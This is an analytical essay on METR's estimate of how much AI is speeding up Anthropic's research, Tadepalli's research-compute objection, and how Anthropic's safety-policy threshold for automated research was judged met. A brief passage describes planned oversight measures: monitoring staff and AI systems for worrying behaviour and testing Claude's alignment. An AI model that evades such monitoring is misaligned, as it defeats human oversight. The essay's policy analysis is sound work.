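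The public can check whether an acceleration occurred more easily than it can check the cause. Even for the acceleration, the step from 1.7x to 1.9x depends on models that only Anthropic can run. KSL says the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Zvi infers that the full case is stronger and that the index is only the part METR could publish. He may be right, but readers cannot give much weight to evidence that METR itself found ambiguous.

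### Where METR thinks it could be wrong

The index favours tasks with answers that a program or a language model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's concern that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. If progress had become 1.9 times as fast on gradable tasks and had not changed on messy ones, the overall acceleration would be 1.45x with both kinds weighted equally.

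METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than the baseline pace, the factor falls from 1.9x to about 1.6x. The normal pace would have to be 46% higher for the factor to fall to 1.3x, the low end of METR's judgement.

The third reason METR may have overestimated is that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. This would affect the share of progress credited to AI more than the measured pace, which includes improvements from any cause. It would also affect the forecast, because a one-off gain from new data would not recur as AI systems improve.

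On the other hand, METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. An average since October 2025 would understate the current pace if most of the acceleration came late in the year. Automating more research could also speed up progress again. The index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so its emphasis on gradable tasks does not necessarily make it overstate progress.

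The finding on bottlenecks is the least secure. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and found no evidence of one that would prevent further progress within a year. But it has little confidence in this assessment, because its view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Bottlenecks also matter for attribution, because a scarce input would limit how much AI assistance could have achieved.

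### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. In his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own and repeats its finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. He doesn't give his own figures for the acceleration or AI's share, so his agreement supports the direction of METR's findings more than the 80% figure.

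McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but is still weighing the pros and cons.

This is a reasonable argument for withholding particular methods, but a weaker one for withholding overall figures, such as the yearly growth rate of research compute. Rivals would learn little from that rate about how to improve a model, but it would help outsiders test the attribution. McCandlish's reasoning also suggests that Anthropic knows of specific causes that others could copy. These could equally be ways of using AI agents or training methods that people invented.

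He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress in the coming weeks. Zvi goes further and wants Congress to obtain the full METR report. Either document could help address the next objection, which concerns a quantity Anthropic can easily measure.

### Tadepalli's objection

METR ruled out one kind of compute as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argues that another kind, research compute, explains much of it. He had earlier shown that AI uplift alone could produce enough acceleration. In the new post, he asks what a sensible laboratory would do with its research compute once AI had made its researchers more productive.

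His answer is that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add chips in step with the uplift, so that it could test the additional ideas. Tadepalli represents this with Greenblatt's equation:

algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Let AI multiply research labour by u, and let Anthropic scale up research compute by the same factor. Algorithmic progress then increases by:

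u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u

On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of this increase and research compute for 45%. Dividing the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same proportions reduces AI's share to 44%, less than half, and assigns 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is still due to other causes.

The objection makes the acceleration easier to explain. If the AECI rises 1.9 times as fast as before while training compute stays on trend, and algorithms account for two thirds of progress, algorithmic progress must be about 2.35 times as fast. The table shows the uplift required for this, with and without additional research compute, for several of METR's figures. Uplift is measured relative to the AI assistance researchers had in the baseline period.

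| Acceleration of the index | Acceleration of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed from AI alone | Uplift needed if research compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.45x | 2.0x | 1.45x |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| 1.9x | 2.35x | 4.7x | 2.35x |
| 3x | 4x | 12x | 4x |

With additional compute, an uplift of 2.35x is enough to explain the main estimate. That is far below what staff report and much closer to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x from code counts, although Kwa's comparison was with researchers who had no AI. Anyone who distrusts the 12x poll therefore has some reason to take Tadepalli's account seriously.

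### What the objection assumes

METR's finding on compute is consistent with Tadepalli's view, because a laboratory can keep training compute on its old trend while research compute grows faster. METR analyzed compute for experiments separately, as a possible bottleneck, and found no evidence of a significant limit in the next 12 months. That also fits Tadepalli's view, since a laboratory that can add chips freely will not run short of them. But the same result would be expected if AI had helped researchers get more out of each experiment. Neither finding shows how fast research compute grew.

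Tadepalli argues that research compute grows because laboratories have an incentive to add it. A laboratory can add compute in full proportion to the uplift only if it can get more at a constant cost per unit. Under that condition, the proportional increase doesn't depend on Greenblatt's exponents. It holds for any production function in which doubling both inputs doubles the output, provided the laboratory values each additional unit of progress equally. Tadepalli likewise writes that his headline result doesn't depend on the specific equation.

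AI's exact share depends on the power assumed for labour. With Greenblatt's alternative powers of 0.3 and 0.7, the same calculation attributes 24% and 56% of the whole acceleration to AI, respectively. AI's share is below half only if the power is below 0.625.

A constant cost is harder to defend. Research compute can come from new chips, from final training runs or from the chips that serve customers. Final training runs would free up little compute if Anthropic resembles OpenAI, where they used about 10% of research and development compute in 2024. Moving all of that to experiments would increase research compute by 11%. For a larger increase, Anthropic would have to buy chips in a tight market or give up revenue by using fewer chips to serve customers, and each additional chip would probably cost it more than the last.

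Greenblatt's equation can include this rising cost. Suppose that the cost of one more unit of research compute grows in proportion to (research compute)^η. A laboratory that balances this cost against the value of faster progress will respond to an uplift of u by multiplying its research compute by:

u^(0.55 / (0.55 + η))

AI's share of the joint gain is then (0.55 + η) / (1 + η), again on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows this share multiplied by METR's 80%.

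| Rise in the cost of additional compute with each doubling | Increase in research compute after a 4x uplift | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8x | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0x | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 1.6x | 78% | 62% |

The claim that AI's share is below half is therefore fragile, since the share returns to 50% if the cost rises by just 15% each time research compute doubles. The broader objection is more robust, because AI's share remains well below 80% even if the cost doubles each time. In this calculation, AI's share is the full 80% only if Anthropic did not increase its research compute at all in response to the uplift.

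Delay would have a similar effect. Chips take time to order and install, and a laboratory may be slow to reassign those it has. If Anthropic had made half of the full adjustment on a logarithmic scale, 57% of the whole acceleration would be attributed to AI. For a 4x uplift, half of the adjustment means doubling research compute instead of quadrupling it.

Research compute was also growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond that trend counts. In the simple version of the argument, with the index at 1.9x, research compute would have to be 2.35 times what its old trend implied. If it used to triple every year, it would now have to be about seven times what it was a year ago. Such an increase should be easy to find in Anthropic's records.

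The calculation treats METR's 80% as the joint gain from AI and additional compute. If METR had already counted research compute among the other causes, the 80% would be AI's alone and would not need to be divided. The objection would then be that METR's 20% for all other causes is too low, since research compute alone should account for 45% of the gain it shares with AI. AI's share could then be at most 55% in the case of constant costs.

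If AI uplift was the reason for adding the chips, one can also credit the chips' effect to AI. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's split can then both be right, because the 80% includes everything that followed from using AI, while the AI share in Tadepalli's split includes only AI's direct effect on research labour.

The direct effect is the right measure for Tadepalli's policy question, since he concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict research compute. Other causes aside, if such a rule had kept Anthropic's research compute on its old trend, an uplift of 2.35x would have raised algorithmic progress by 2.35^0.55, or 1.6x, and total progress by 1.4x instead of 1.9x. More than half of the acceleration would have disappeared, even though Anthropic's researchers would have had the same AI systems. A figure that credits the induced compute to AI would not show this.

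A record of Anthropic's research compute from before October 2025 to the present could narrow the dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, already proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that laboratories should share, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A share at one date cannot show an acceleration, so the record would need to give the amount of compute used for experiments in each quarter. If that amount stayed on its old trend, Tadepalli's explanation fails. If it rose well above the trend, dated purchase decisions would help show whether AI uplift was the reason.

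## Safety thresholds that depend on attribution

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration matters because the company's safety policy attaches extra duties to fast progress only if AI is a plausible cause. Anyone who writes such a rule has to choose a measure of progress, a baseline and a standard of evidence, and decide whether forecasts count as evidence and who judges it. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

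### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. That is a test of capability alone. Anthropic also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which it defines by three conditions:

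- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity.
- Even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

The current rate has to be double two different baselines, which amounts to:

r ≥ 2 × max(f, c)

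- r is the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects.
- f is the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions to research.
- c is the rate it would now expect without such contributions.

These rates are on a logarithmic scale, so in Anthropic's example, doubling a ninefold yearly growth in effective compute means growth of about 81-fold.

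The table applies the test to four cases, with the fastest earlier rate set to 1.

| Case | Rate without AI, c | Actual rate, r | r / f | r / c | Doubles both baselines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| A hiring wave does half the work | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | No |
| METR's central figures for Anthropic | 1.18 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | No |

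Anthropic intended the result in the first row. It clarified in its July revision that steady or slowing progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue as it is, with other factors slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up.

The last row uses METR's estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the actual rate would be double the rate without AI once it reached about 2.7 times the old rate. However, METR's baseline period already included some help from AI. Excluding that help would lower c and put Anthropic closer to its threshold than the table suggests.

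The condition on cause is much looser than the one on speed. It requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and even the 44% share that Tadepalli calculated could qualify. AI's exact contribution matters more for estimating c, so the speed condition already involves a difficult attribution problem.

Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold in April 2026, after readers asked for more clarity, and again in July. It described the April update as minor. The July version took effect a week before the company assessed its models for its August risk report. In the list of changes, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

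### What follows from crossing it

Anthropic's plans for this threshold are mostly about monitoring and security. It will keep central records of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will test Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings. It also wants its own testers to get around its safeguards better than everyone in its bug-bounty programmes combined. By April 2026 Anthropic had already launched the ambitious security projects that the policy calls for.

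Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even the most powerful states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Developers should also make equally strong arguments that insiders, including the chief executive, could not misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by themselves. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard on its own.

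The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in only two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. In other situations, it would only "strongly consider" a pause.

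These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that it concludes have crossed the threshold. Its November decision was about future models and the overall pace, so the company may have met the threshold without having any highly capable model. The commitment for when Anthropic is ahead covers this case, since it includes models that Anthropic will imminently develop. The rule on outside review may not cover it, because that rule requires a full review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. In a separate part of the policy, Anthropic promises outside review of risk reports once it meets the threshold, but gives less detail about access.

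### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes this as a comparison with research without AI assistance, which corresponds to c. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up. But the company called its models a key factor in the faster trends that continued into July.

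METR reviewed the report separately and derived its figure of 1.97x from the private version. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed more about how to describe a result so close to the threshold than about the evidence.

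Zvi gives the estimates from two later system cards: at least 1.5x for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7x for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic changed its position twice in the prospectus between 26 October and 10 November.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Acceleration below 2x as of 15 July |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Acceleration of at least 1.5x |
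| 26 October | Share prospectus | It might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the amendment is about future models and the overall trend. Anthropic judged past results in August and expected ones in November, so the change between the two dates doesn't mean that progress suddenly sped up. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

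The setting may also have influenced the decision. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. A company about to sell shares therefore has a reason to warn investors early, whereas a company whose own policy would burden it has a reason to wait. The decision's appearance in a prospectus is weak evidence that the data had changed, although neither incentive makes the decision wrong.

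Anthropic has promised a fuller explanation. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the company's own analysis of its progress would include its position under the policy and new safety measures. Anthropic also promised in the Mythos 5.2 card to say more about acceleration. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* adds that Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications, and had not said what it would do in response.

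Cotra had concluded on 6 November, before the decision, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She relied on METR's findings that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was probably the main reason it remained so. METR also found no serious bottleneck, which supports the claim that the policy's condition about further acceleration is met. But METR compared recent progress with an average pace, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. This difference matters because METR suspected that the baseline period was unusually slow. METR's central figures also put the pace at less than twice what it would have been without AI.

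According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the benchmark evidence supports an even smaller acceleration, about 1.4x, because part of the rise was a one-off gain from the larger training run behind Claude Mythos. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Cotra's conclusion is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish it. Anthropic's decision does not confirm it either, because the company said it did not base the decision on current models.

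### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew the line

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. This is a test of uplift, and OpenAI can apply it without measuring the rate of progress. OpenAI asked researchers nearly the same question in its small poll, which compared its latest internal model with a human engineer.

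A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The second criterion depends on both speed and cause, but it requires a far greater acceleration than Anthropic's threshold does.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 likewise separates speed from capability. One level applies when developers have used a model to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Another applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at comparable cost.

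All three companies combine a capability test with a test of how much AI speeds up progress. Only Anthropic lists other possible causes of a speedup and compares the current pace with the pace expected without AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks, so these descriptions apply to the 2025 versions.

### Whether the cause should matter

The main argument for an attribution test is that the cause of a speed-up helps predict what comes next. A hiring wave can double the pace of research, but a laboratory cannot keep doubling its staff every few months. AI assistance, however, may improve with each model it helps to build. 80,000 Hours gives an example in which two years' worth of progress takes one year, the next two years' worth takes six months, and the two after that take three months and then six weeks. Eight years of progress at the original pace would then take less than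 two years, compared with four years at a steady doubled pace. Two laboratories with identical progress so far could therefore need very different preparations, depending on the cause.

A threshold based only on speed would also impose duties on developers for ordinary growth. A small company that buys more chips and catches up with its rivals might improve at several times its earlier pace without any prospect of runaway progress. It would then have to take precautions against a feedback loop it does not have. Regulators would also learn little when a developer crossed the threshold, since so many things could cause it.

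An argument against the test is that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, whatever causes it. Suppose a new security system takes twelve months to build. If capabilities improve at twice their old pace, models will make what used to be two years of progress before the system is ready, whether the cause is AI, staff or compute. The cause affects how much worse the problem may become, but not how far behind safety staff are now.

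Proof of the cause also comes late, because even a doubling of the index could take about a year to show after a new assistant arrives, and establishing its cause takes longer. Anthropic's policy partly solves this by letting the company act on what it expects. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than past trends. Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

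An attribution test makes the developer's control of the evidence more important. Outsiders can see a fast public trend, but they cannot tell whether AI or research compute caused it. The developer can also choose how to count joint effects. Counting chips it bought because of AI uplift as "compute" raises its estimate of c and moves it further from the threshold, without any change in its research.

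These arguments favour basing early precautions on the speed of progress alone and requiring attribution only for more demanding duties. In its policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding duties, may be sensible. For example, a 1.5x acceleration from any cause could require more frequent reports and an outside review, while a commitment to delay development could depend on evidence that AI was driving the trend.

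Another approach ties the duty to each new model instead of the rate of progress. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable successors. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait has a larger effect as progress speeds up. Fourteen days is about 8% of the interval between models if they appear every six months, and 15% if they appear every three. Nobody has to establish why the interval became shorter. But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and outsiders cannot check whether it observes the wait.

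### How much proof to require

Anthropic's policy does not state how confident the company must be that progress has doubled. The October 2024 version required the company to make an affirmative case that its models were far enough from a threshold, while the current version requires it to determine that it has reached one. As a result, unclear evidence now favours carrying on rather than taking precautions.

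METR's main estimate of 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, shows how much the burden of proof matters. In the table, other estimates are assumed to have the same proportional uncertainty.

| The threshold counts as crossed if | Central estimate required | Does METR's estimate qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| the whole interval is at or above 2x | about 2.5x | No |
| the central estimate is at or above 2x | 2x | No |
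| the interval includes 2x or more | about 1.4x | Yes |

Under the strictest burden of proof, a developer could continue until its estimated acceleration was well above the agreed limit. Under the loosest, Anthropic would have counted as over the limit by the time of the Opus 5.5 card, if the card's estimate was as uncertain as METR's. The loosest standard would also produce frequent false alarms. The apparent bend in the trend after Claude Mythos Preview in April could have triggered one, although Anthropic's next model was close to the old trend.

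A point estimate hides this choice. Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, and treating that as a clear "no" gives a tiny difference far more weight than the data can support. If METR's interval is read as a probability distribution, the chance that the true factor exceeds two is roughly 40%. At that probability, acting is worthwhile if a missed crossing would do more than 1.5 times as much damage as a false alarm:

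probability × cost of a missed crossing > (1 − probability) × cost of a false alarm

Better records and outside review cause little disruption compared with an undetected feedback loop, so a 40% chance seems more than enough to require them. A long halt to development is much more disruptive and could reasonably require stronger evidence. The burden of proof should therefore vary with the duty, but Anthropic uses one threshold for several duties that differ greatly in how disruptive they are.

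### What developers would have to report

An index score and a verdict are not enough for outsiders to check a decision of this kind. They would need at least:

- the score of every recent model, including unreleased ones, with the date on which most employees could first use it;
- the three or more generations that define the fastest earlier pace, which the developer should choose before it sees the newest results;
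- quarterly figures for staff, training compute, research compute and the compute that runs AI assistants;
- the estimated pace without AI, with an interval and the rule for dividing joint gains;
- the forecasts behind any decision based on expected progress.

Brinsa considers the date of general access inside the company one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment, because it shows when an unreleased model could begin to help with research. The quarterly figures would let outsiders check for a surge in hiring or research compute. They would reveal far less about particular methods than the experiment records METR saw.

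Forecasts are harder to publish because they may reveal a developer's plans. A developer could instead give them to an outside reviewer when it makes the decision and publish them once the models are released. Everyone else would have to trust the reviewer until then, but could later judge whether the developer's expectations had been reasonable. Without such a record, if a developer crosses the threshold "by expectation", nobody can later show that its expectation was wrong.

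Risk reports also need someone to check them. In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring independent audits of these reports and employee-like access for outside evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports both ideas but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined developer could not game. He adds that laboratories have not fully kept their promise to provide this access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

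Stricter duties could also make developers less open. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing a good deal in August, some of it alarming. If such disclosures trigger burdensome obligations, developers have a reason to disclose less or to stop measuring their own acceleration. A reporting duty that applies regardless of the pace of progress would remove part of that incentive, because developers could not avoid it by finding that AI did not cause the acceleration.
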